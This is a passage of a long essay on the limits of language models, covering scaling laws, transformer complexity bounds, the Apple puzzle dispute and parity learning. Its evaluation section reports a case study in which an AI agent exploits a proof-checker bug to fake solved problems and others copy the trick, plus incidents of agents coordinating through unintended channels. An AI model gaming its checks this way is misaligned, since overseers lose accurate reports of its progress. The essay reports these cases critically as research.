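| 100,000,000 | 1.76 | 1.56 |

No analysis of the first four rows could tell the two cases apart. If networks of this kind never learned the missing structure, the last row would also be the same in both cases, and a permanent weakness would look exactly like noise. Failing to predict the missing 0.2 bits might be harmless, as with the pseudorandom string that no feasible method can predict, or those bits might contain much of what a scientist needs.

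Scaling laws are still useful for predicting what scaling up the same method will bring. Genewein and colleagues report that these laws have predicted the performance of much larger models in the same family remarkably well, though they have failed in other settings. They are much less informative about what a different method could do with the same data, which one would need to know to recognise a barrier.

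### How tools and extra computation can hide a limit

If a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on only 1% of attempts, giving it 300 independent attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer raises its success rate to about 95%. A test that reports only the final result will make the model look very capable, but someone who uses the same model on work that no program can check will get a 1% success rate.

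The computation needed for each success is a better warning sign. If harder problems reduce the chance of success per attempt to 0.01%, the system needs 30,000 attempts to keep its 95% score, which takes a hundred times as much computation. Researchers could detect this in advance if they reported the computation used along with the score and also tested the model with a single attempt.

Notes can similarly hide a model's lack of lasting learning. A model that writes down what it learns about a new job may do as well as a new employee for the first few weeks. After two years, the notes may be too long to use well, whereas the employee will have turned most of that experience into habit. A test lasting a day, or even a month, would not reveal this difference.

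Optimists can fairly reply that a limit doesn't matter if tools always make up for it. People rely on calculators and notebooks, and nobody calls poor mental arithmetic a barrier to human science. But a tool may work in the tests and fail in the jobs the tests are supposed to represent. To check for this, researchers have to take the tools away or lengthen the task until the tools stop helping.

### The evaluation problem

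Tests also stop measuring improvement once models score close to 100%, and Genewein and colleagues say that this now happens faster and faster. Their examples are GPQA, SWE-bench and FrontierMath, which test expert knowledge, software engineering and advanced mathematics. Models above human level are also hard to test, because there are no human answers to compare with and people can't check the work quickly enough. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem.

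Shortcomings are harder to detect when a system searches hard for a high score, because it may find faults in the test. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Anyone who counted solved problems would have concluded that the agents were still making progress, although they had reached the limit of what they could prove.

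Genewein and colleagues say that recent incidents have followed a similar pattern. When groups of agents with a lot of computation couldn't reach a goal by the usual methods, they began to look for other ways and to coordinate, in some cases perhaps through unintended communication channels. Designers build an automatic scorer to judge the behaviour they expect, so it can miss most of what such a group does.

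Still, the case study gives some grounds for optimism. Several agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to reach the experimenters or punish the cheats. Using AIs to watch for cheating might therefore help, provided they don't join in.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two other remedies. The first is to generate new tests automatically. *SuperARC*, for example, produces tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, so it should be possible to keep making harder ones. By Chaitin's theorem, however, the program that generates a task gives only an upper limit on its complexity, so a task meant to require a long rule may have a short solution that its designers missed. The second remedy is to judge systems by open-ended achievements, such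 as scientific discoveries. These are harder to fake, but they are rare, so the feedback is slow and noisy.

### A stall followed by a surprise

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed like the brain, thinks it would be a serious mistake to take a clear stall in language models as a sign that advanced AI is far away, as many people would. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever tools and training developers add. He doesn't defend that prediction there. He says we will probably find out soon whether it is right, and his argument is about what comes afterwards.

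Byrnes believes that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly simple and very general learning method that nobody has worked out yet. A program that used this method would have to learn language and science from scratch, whereas a language model gets a head start by learning to imitate what people have written. The new program would therefore look feeble next to language models for a long time and attract little money or attention. By the time it could do intellectual work that they can't, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems, and it would need very little further research to become superhuman.

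He guesses that the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step. He also thinks that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system from scratch, so tens of thousands of groups could do it once the method was known. In this scenario, experiments might correctly reveal the limits of language models, which would lead people to relax at the wrong moment.

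Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it. Critics answer that chess programs in general took many years to pass through the range of human skill. They also expect the first version of any new method to be inefficient, so it would appear on a large cluster of computers, probably combined with a language model, well before anyone could run it on one graphics card.

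Another objection is that natural selection improves brains through small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so a partial copy of the brain's method should be useful too. On Byrnes's account, though, a partial copy could be useful to an animal and still be worse than a language model at everything it does. His scenario requires the missing pieces to add little until nearly all of them are in place. This is a strong assumption, and no one has shown that it holds for the brain's method.

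The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects a much smoother transition. If language models stalled, it argues, the laboratories would spend a few months trying out proposals that already exist, and progress would resume from about where it had stopped. For a rough idea of how long a new discovery might take, it uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has gone on for $a$ years will probably go on for about as long again. In one form of the rule, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

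$$P(\text{wait}>t)=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The forecast is weak because it uses a single interval for each kind of discovery and ignores everything else we know about AI. Still, it shows that someone can believe a new method is necessary without concluding that advanced AI is far off.

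Genewein and colleagues argue that even AI systems well short of human level could also speed up the search for the missing parts. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more people takes years, but if AI systems could do the work, a little over a year of growth in effective compute at the present rate would be enough to run 18 times as many of them at the same cost. Experiments would still take time, however many researchers there were. Byrnes doubts that language models will become researchers in this sense, and expects them to remain useful tools, like search engines and programming libraries.

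Recent history supports the gradual view. Chain of thought, tool use and reinforcement learning all worked as additions to existing language models and extended what the models could do. But that record may be misleading, because a method that couldn't be combined with language models would have attracted little attention, as Byrnes predicts. Even if the missing parts arrive one at a time, there might be little time to prepare, because AI-assisted research would shorten the gap between the first sign of a new method and its full development.

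### What safety researchers should work on now

If weaknesses and new methods both became apparent years in advance, safety researchers could study today's systems and change their plans when necessary. Otherwise, they have to decide now how much effort to put into methods that don't yet exist.

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who later led safety research on language models at OpenAI, argued for studying current methods. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for human-level AI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and argued that it deserved priority because researchers could start at once with existing learning algorithms, whereas they could say little about methods not yet invented.

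He also gave a reason not to wait for the details. Suppose there are several possible designs, and the likeliest has a 25% chance of being the one that developers use. Researchers who simply bet on that design will be right one time in four. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make their work at most four times as productive. In general, the advantage is at most

$$\frac{1}{\text{probability of the likeliest design}}$$

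The bound is reassuring when one design stands out, but much less reassuring when a thousand designs are equally likely. Christiano replied that whatever people build will probably share techniques with current systems, so part of the work should carry over. He added that the work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, when it is also most likely to use familiar methods. If such systems could not be made safe, it would be important to learn that early, because the world would then need agreements not to build them.

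Kosoy prefers theory that doesn't depend on deep learning. In the interview with Petillo, she says that we don't know whether today's algorithms will lead to human-level AI. Even if they do, nobody has a good mathematical account of why they work, so it is hard to prove anything about how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. She starts instead from AIXI and the theory of reinforcement learning, and tries to add what they lack, such as an agent's place within the world it models. She wants the result to cover any agent, including people, because an AI learning human values needs some account of what it means for a person to have them. If someone later explains deep learning mathematically, she hopes to fit that explanation into her theory.

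The main risk of her approach is that it may take too long. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected AI to take several decades to become an existential danger, and she sees laws that delay it as a way to gain time for the theory. Critics add that such theories have so far made few predictions that anyone can test on real systems. Christiano's approach has looked better since 2016, in that the leading systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. But if Byrnes is right, that could remain true until about two years before superintelligence. He therefore argues that people have to start preparing for brain-like AI while it still seems irrelevant, and he studies the brain for clues about what such AI would be like.

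The positions lead to different expectations about the next few years:

| View | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits show early | Small networks fail in the same ways as large ones, and gains shrink well before they stop | Skills that had improved steadily stall without warning |
| Limits can stay hidden | Test scores keep rising while models fail at long jobs and at work that no program can check | Small experiments predict most of the important failures of large models |
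| Language models stall and another method overtakes them | Brain-like methods look unimpressive until shortly before they surpass people | Language models run large projects alone, or parts of a brain-like method improve them |
| Research fills the gaps gradually | Stalls last months, and new parts work as additions to existing models | A stall lasts many years despite heavy spending and help from AI |

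## What a transformer can compute

A transformer's fixed number of layers is the best-studied limit that comes from a network's design. Assuming a standard conjecture, theorists have proved that it rules out some computations, and experimenters have looked for the predicted failures.

### Why the number of layers matters

A transformer processes all the symbols of its input in parallel. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions and does a small calculation with it, and the next layer starts from the results. A network with 100 layers can do a huge number of calculations at once, but it can't do a long series in which each calculation needs the result of the one before. A longer input doesn't remove this limit, because it adds positions but no layers.

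For some tasks this is no disadvantage. A person would count a million votes one by one to find out whether most are "yes", but a component that receives them all at once can find out in one step. Such a component is a threshold gate, which checks whether at least a given number of its inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Adding, multiplying and sorting are all in TC⁰.

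*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC⁰. The main assumption is that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This is generous, because real networks use a fixed precision, such as 16 or 32 bits. If some widely believed conjectures hold, such a transformer can't solve every system of linear equations or every planning problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought still tend to put them inside TC⁰.

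### Following five objects through many swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. The task is to say where each cup ends up.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two in the opposite order would give C A B D E instead of B C A D E, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough.

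David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects through a sequence of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of simple two-input gates whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰, and most complexity theorists think it contains more, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through swap sequences of every length, whatever its weights. A fixed number of layers is enough for four cups or fewer. The difference arises for the same algebraic reason that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula.

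Unlike many impossibility proofs, this one rules out good approximations as well as perfect performance. Suppose a fixed-depth network gave the right answer for 90% of random sequences at every length, where each step could be any rearrangement of the cups. Someone could then disguise any particular sequence as a random one by adding a random rearrangement to the end of each step and undoing it at the start of the next, then undoing the last one in the answer. Running the network on several disguised versions and taking the most common answer would almost certainly solve the original, so the network could be turned into a fixed-depth network that solves every sequence.

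In practice, the limit on tracking cups is very mild. A network can work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, at the same time. It can then combine those results in pairs, halving their number each round. Twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps. If each round took two layers, a 100-layer network could in principle handle about a quadrillion swaps. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a network can do every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. So if a large modern network loses track after 1,000 swaps, the theorem is not the reason. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their bounds apply only to sufficiently long inputs.

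The limit is more serious when nobody knows how to combine steps in this way. To know what an arbitrary program does at step 1,000, one generally has to know the contents of its memory after step 999. Most complexity theorists think no general shortcut exists, so a fixed number of layers could carry out far fewer steps.

Older recurrent networks don't have this problem with the cups. They read one symbol at a time and update a running summary, so each extra swap adds a step of calculation. But each update has to wait for the last one, which makes training slow. Transformers replaced recurrent networks partly because they can process a whole text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

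### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

The theorems describe what a transformer can compute with the best possible weights, which training may not find. To test what training does find, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. The training sequences had at most 40 symbols, and the test sequences had between 41 and 500. A network should succeed on the longer sequences only if it has learned the right method rather than patterns specific to short sequences.

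They grouped the tasks by a hierarchy that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed in 1956, which ranks problems by the kind of memory they need. Tracking a walk around a small circle needs only a fixed amount of memory, because only the current position matters. Reversing a string needs a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible. Copying a string needs something like a tape, whose entries can be read in any order.

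Besides transformers, Delétang and colleagues tested plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, recurrent networks with better control over what they remember. They also gave some recurrent networks an external stack or tape. The table shows the percentage of symbols each type got right on the longer sequences, in its best training run. Guessing would score 50%, except on the circular walk and sorting, where it would score 20%. They counted 90% as success.

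| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Walk around a circle | 100 | 100 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy a string | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
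| Sort | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |
| Tasks solved, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

External memory made a large difference. Delétang and colleagues found that a stack network that could reverse strings put each symbol on the stack until the input ended, then took them off one by one. The networks that failed could fit the short sequences perfectly, but more training data and time did not help them. The researchers suggested that this might imply hard limits on what scaling can achieve.

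The TC⁰ theorem doesn't explain most of the transformer's results. Threshold circuits can copy and reverse a sequence, which only requires moving symbols around. They can also add numbers, follow a walk around a circle and check whether a count is even, though gradient descent often fails to learn that last task. Delétang and colleagues instead point to the position codes, which tell a transformer where each symbol stands. A network trained on 40 positions has had no training on the code for position 150. The first layer's activity looked similar for sequences of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for 150. They tried five ways of encoding position, including two designed for longer inputs, and none solved the problem.

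They also say they can't rule out that some set of weights would work. The experiment is strong evidence that these networks didn't learn general methods from short examples, but weak evidence about what a transformer could compute. The main tests also made the networks fill in the whole answer without using any of their earlier output as input, a restriction that today's reasoning models don't have.

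### What written steps add

The TC⁰ theorem doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output. In the cups example, such a model can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous arrangement and the next swap, so a few layers are enough to produce it. The same network can therefore track a thousand swaps by writing a thousand lines.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on the chain's length.

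| Growth in written steps | Steps for 1,000 input symbols | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| Quadratic | about 1,000,000 | Also, for example, whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
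| Polynomial | any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time according to a table of rules. Copying out the whole tape at each step would be wasteful. Instead, the transformer writes one short record per step, containing the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next record, the transformer does the following:

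1. It adds up all the recorded moves to find which cell the machine is now reading.
2. It looks back for the last time the machine was at that cell and retrieves the symbol written there. If there was no such time, it uses the original content of the cell.
3. It applies the machine's rule for that state and symbol, and writes the result as a new record.

A fixed number of layers can do all of this, however long the tape. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a bound in the other direction. For an input of $n$ symbols and $t$ written steps, where $t$ is at least $n$,

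$$\text{TIME}(t)\;\subseteq\;\text{CoT}(t)\;\subseteq\;\widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2+n^2)$$

The middle term is the set of problems that transformers can solve with $t$ written steps, and the outer terms are the sets that Turing machines can solve in the given time (the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored). So with $t$ written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in $t$ steps, but none that takes a Turing machine more than roughly $t^2$ steps. A problem that takes an ordinary computer exponentially long will therefore also need an exponentially long chain of thought.

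The construction differs slightly from standard transformers. It idealises how attention selects earlier symbols, changes how the network rescales its internal numbers, and lets the precision of those numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result for fixed precision, in which a chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

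Li and Wang proved that a transformer can be Turing complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, with a fixed number of weights stored in a fixed number of bits. Earlier proofs needed a larger or more precise network for longer inputs. Theirs needs only a longer context window, the stretch of text the model can draw on at one time.

They treat this window as a queue. At each step the oldest symbol drops out at one end, and the network combines it with the current state of the computation to write a new symbol at the other end. The machine's memory cycles through the window in this way, so the window only has to be about as long as the memory the computation needs, even if the computation takes far more steps. If a Turing machine uses 1,000 cells for a million steps, a window of roughly 1,000 symbols is enough, although the transformer may have to write about a billion symbols.

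Li and Wang present this as an answer to the worry that a lifelong learner such as AIXI would need an ever larger network. Only the position codes have to change as the window grows. But the window must hold the whole input, so an agent could access its entire history only if the window kept growing.

The fixed number of layers therefore limits a model that has to answer at once, but it isn't a barrier in principle. An ordinary extension, which developers already use in their reasoning models, removes the limit. Ebtekar and colleagues think that attention and reasoning modes are moving the leading kinds of model towards universal computation, which would let them express all the programs that Solomonoff induction considers.

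### Being able to compute something and learning to do it

In these proofs, mathematicians choose the weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their positive results don't imply that a transformer can learn to use written steps effectively. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one fixed transformer can compute anything computable given the right prompt, and adds the same caution. It also notes that practical systems have a limited context window.

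Universality alone is worth very little, as one of Li and Wang's own examples makes clear. They observe that a transformer could in principle run Leonid Levin's universal search, a method that solves any problem whose answers can be checked by trying out all possible programs. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give its cost. If the best program $A$ for a task has a length of $\ell(A)$ bits and takes time $T_A$, universal search takes at most

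$$T_U\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A$$

Suppose the best program is 100 bits long and finishes in one second. The limit is then $2^{100}$ seconds, or about 40 billion trillion years. If experience with similar tasks lets the learner describe the same program in 20 bits, the limit falls to $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days, and with 10 bits it falls to about 17 minutes.

Achille and Soatto conclude that when answers can be checked, the purpose of learning is to save time. They prove that the largest possible speed-up, measured in bits, equals the information the training data share with the solution. Brute force with a reliable checker can also produce high scores, so they would rather measure success per unit of time or computation.

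### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The difference between representing a method and carrying it out was central to the 2025 dispute over the Apple study that Marcus welcomed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves discs one at a time and never puts a larger one on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of coloured pieces change places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks.

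The Apple team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long chains of thought, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. As with the Tower of Hanoi, putting the solution procedure for Checkers Jumping in the prompt made almost no difference.

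*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten text fragments to write, so a limit of 64,000 fragments leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 discs require but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. Some River Crossing puzzles were also impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat that holds three people can bring at most five pairs across. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

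Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would have taken about 330,000. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models may have memorized, but they clearly had access to the right method.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result still held, because most of the failures occurred on smaller puzzles. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Solving eight discs takes 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the output limit, and suggests that the models stopped early when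 they could have continued. Some answers did include a note that the list was being cut short to keep it from getting too long, which can explain why a list is unfinished but not why it has an illegal move near the beginning.

But accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, because the chance of an error compounds with each move and each additional disc roughly doubles the number of moves. With an independent 1% chance of error per move, a model would solve five discs 73% of the time, eight discs 8% of the time and nine discs less than 1% of the time.

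A constant error rate isn't the whole explanation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs. In River Crossing it made only about four correct moves, and it failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. The Apple researchers suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 with random word choice switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed.

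None of this fits a limit on what transformers can represent. The procedure for the Tower of Hanoi needs only a simple decision at each move, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows how written steps can keep track of the discs. The models had not learned to carry out the procedure reliably, which is a serious weakness, but better training could reduce it without changing the network's design.

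Shojaee and colleagues reject tools in these tests because they want to measure reasoning, much as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand. This is fair for their purpose, but the weakness matters for advanced AI only in work that the model can't hand over to a program.

### Later tests and current models

Later studies have looked more closely at where the errors arise. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. Its first 22 moves were correct, but then it placed disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. It was no longer tracking the discs' positions correctly, an error much like losing track of the cups. It kept producing invalid moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127.

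*LEAD* (2026) uses a test that can separate such lapses from poor decisions. It gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping and makes them write both the next move and the resulting arrangement. A model can get either one right and the other wrong. In one version, the model sees only the current arrangement and produces a single move, so mistakes in its earlier reasoning can't affect its answer.

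*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a puzzle's learnability depends on how many moves are available and how local each move's effect is, as well as on the length of the solution. At size ten, the worst case in Blocks World takes on the order of ten moves, Checkers Jumping takes 120 and the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023. Length alone can't explain the results of the Apple study, because its models failed at River Crossing after only a few moves.

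The leading models of 2026 are several generations newer than those in the Apple study and can complete much longer tasks. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is good evidence that a limit of a few dozen steps doesn't apply to current systems as people use them. It is weaker evidence about unaided reasoning, because these systems can run code, store intermediate results and correct their mistakes. A model could finish a 12-hour programming task and still make an error when writing out a list of 1,023 moves without running code.

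## What gradient descent can find

Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it may never find the weights for a computation that a transformer could carry out. The ideal agent avoids this problem by considering every program from the start.

### A hidden set of five bits

Suppose each example is a string of 50 random bits with a label. Five of the 50 positions matter, and the label is "odd" if they contain an odd number of 1s and "even" otherwise. The learner has to work out which five they are. This is a parity problem, and the number of possible sets is

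$$\binom{50}{5}=2{,}118{,}760$$

so it takes about 21 bits to specify one.

Any two of these sets give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 21 examples, about one wrong set is left on average. After 31, the chance that any is left is about one in a thousand. The ideal agent must also learn that the labels follow a parity rule, but a short program can express that rule, so this takes few extra examples.

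Ordinary computers can solve the problem too. A laptop can check two million sets against 31 examples in about a second. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, works for larger hidden sets. Each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the set, and slightly more than 50 examples usually determine the answer. (Elimination breaks down if some labels are wrong, and nobody knows a fast method for large sets in that case.) So a network that fails here has missed a pattern that a practical method could find, which isn't true of a network that fails to predict a pseudorandom string.

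### Why the gradient carries so little signal

A network whose current guess uses four of the right positions and one wrong one gives the right label exactly half the time, no better than chance. Swapping the wrong position for the right one would raise its accuracy to 100%, but the intermediate steps toward that swap show no improvement. If the label were instead the majority value of the five bits, the same guess would already be right 81% of the time, which would give gradient descent a starting point for improvement.

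To make this exact, write each bit and each label as +1 or −1, so that the label for a hidden set $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$. If the network's output is $f_w(x)$ and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_w\nabla f_w\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S\nabla f_w\big]$$

Only the second term depends on the hidden set. The products for different sets are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squared lengths of the second term, added up over all sets, can't exceed $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_w\|^2$. With $N$ possible sets, the average is therefore

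$$\frac1N\sum_S\big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\nabla f_w]\big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_w\|^2}{N}$$

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a bound of this form for several common losses. The bound holds for any network design, including deeper or wider ones. Taking square roots gives the typical size of the signal relative to the gradients on single examples.

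| Hidden set | Possible sets | Bits needed to specify one | Typical signal, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 19,600 | 14 | 1 part in 140 |
| 5 of 50 | 2,118,760 | 21 | 1 part in 1,456 |
| 10 of 50 | 10 billion | 33 | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 25 of 50 | 126 trillion | 47 | 1 part in 11 million |

From the first row to the last, the ideal agent needs about three times as many examples, while the signal shrinks by a factor of about 80,000. In the last row, the signal is close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers.

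A more general result covers every method that learns only from averages. In the statistical-query model, the learner can ask for the average of any quantity computed from an example and its label, and receives an answer that is accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$. Gradient descent on large batches is roughly of this kind, with one query per weight at each step. If the quantity lies between −1 and 1, the argument about perpendicular axes shows that at most $1/\tau^2$ of the possible sets would move the answer noticeably. Each query can therefore rule out at most that many sets, and the number of queries $q$ has to be about

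$$q\;\ge\;N\tau^2$$

Averaging over $B$ examples gives a tolerance of about $1/\sqrt{B}$, so $q\times B$ has to be at least about $N$. Since $q$ counts weights times steps, $q\times B$ roughly measures the computation used in training, so learning from averages takes about as much computation as trying every set. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) compares this requirement, which is of order $n^k$ for a hidden set of $k$ among $n$ bits, with the roughly $k\log n$ examples that contain enough information to identify the set.

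The bound doesn't cover a gradient computed from one example, which isn't an average and can reveal that example's label exactly. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the hidden set from a list of such gradients. Networks can learn parities efficiently this way, but only from elaborate starting weights that wouldn't arise by chance. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, add that one well-known version of the impossibility proof holds only if the small errors in the gradient are of an especially unhelpful kind. The theorem therefore doesn't settle what happens when developers train a normal network from random weights.

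### What networks learned in practice

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one wide hidden layer on parity rules whose hidden set included each position with probability one half. The networks were large enough to represent every such rule. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable training time. An ideal agent would need little more than 30 examples to identify the rule.

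Networks can learn smaller hidden sets. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on hidden sets of up to four bits among up to 30, and of three among 50. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The weights on the relevant positions were already growing during the flat period, so the networks did not find the answer by luck alone. Training time roughly matched the statistical-query bound, and it grew faster at larger sizes.

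Accuracy alone would have shown no sign of learning until shortly before the network succeeded. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't show whether a network will never learn a task or needs ten times as long. Measuring the weights can show which is true, at least when the experimenter already knows which positions matter.

The difficult part of learning a parity is finding the set of relevant positions. When those positions are known in advance, a suitable recurrent network can learn the task, as several did in the experiments of Delétang and colleagues.

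### Learning with intermediate steps

Training becomes much easier if the examples include partial results. If the five hidden bits are $a$ to $e$, each example could also show whether $a$ and $b$ contain an odd number of 1s, then whether $a$, $b$ and $c$ do, and so on up to all five. Each of these four labels depends on only two earlier values. The first depends on two of the original bits, which form 1,225 possible pairs. The second depends on the first label and one more bit, and adding that label to the list makes 1,275 possible pairs. The learner then has four small searches with 5,204 possibilities in total, instead of one search with over two million. The typical signal in each search is up to about 1 part in 36.

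Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a simple recurrent network trained in this way can learn parities over half of the input bits in a number of training steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The network receives the correct earlier results during training but later has to rely on its own, so errors can build up. The final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so four steps with a 1% error rate each give at most 4%.

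They also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned 32-bit parities easily with intermediate labels, but learned nothing about them in over two million training steps without the labels. In an earlier experiment that Wies and colleagues cite, writing out the intermediate calculations raised a model's accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%.

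The theorem extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. One can write such a calculation as a circuit of simple gates and give the network the output of every gate as a label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from inputs and final answers alone. The intermediate labels make them learnable because they include the values that would be hidden in a good cipher.

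Kim and Suzuki obtained a stronger result for a one-layer transformer, which learns a parity in a single update when it receives the correct intermediate results. In a harder version, where the model has to build each step on its own earlier outputs, the number of updates grows logarithmically, provided the model uses extra data to check its intermediate steps and discards uninformative ones. Kim and Suzuki made the problem easier by fixing part of the network in advance to turn the average of two values into their parity, so training only has to find which values to combine.

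These results help explain why training on reasoning traces works so well. A worked solution in a textbook, or a chain of thought copied from a stronger model, splits one infeasible search into many easy ones. But the traces have to come from a person or model that can already solve the problem, or at least recognize a useful partial result. Wies and colleagues used labels in proportion to the length of the input, and left open whether a few would be enough.

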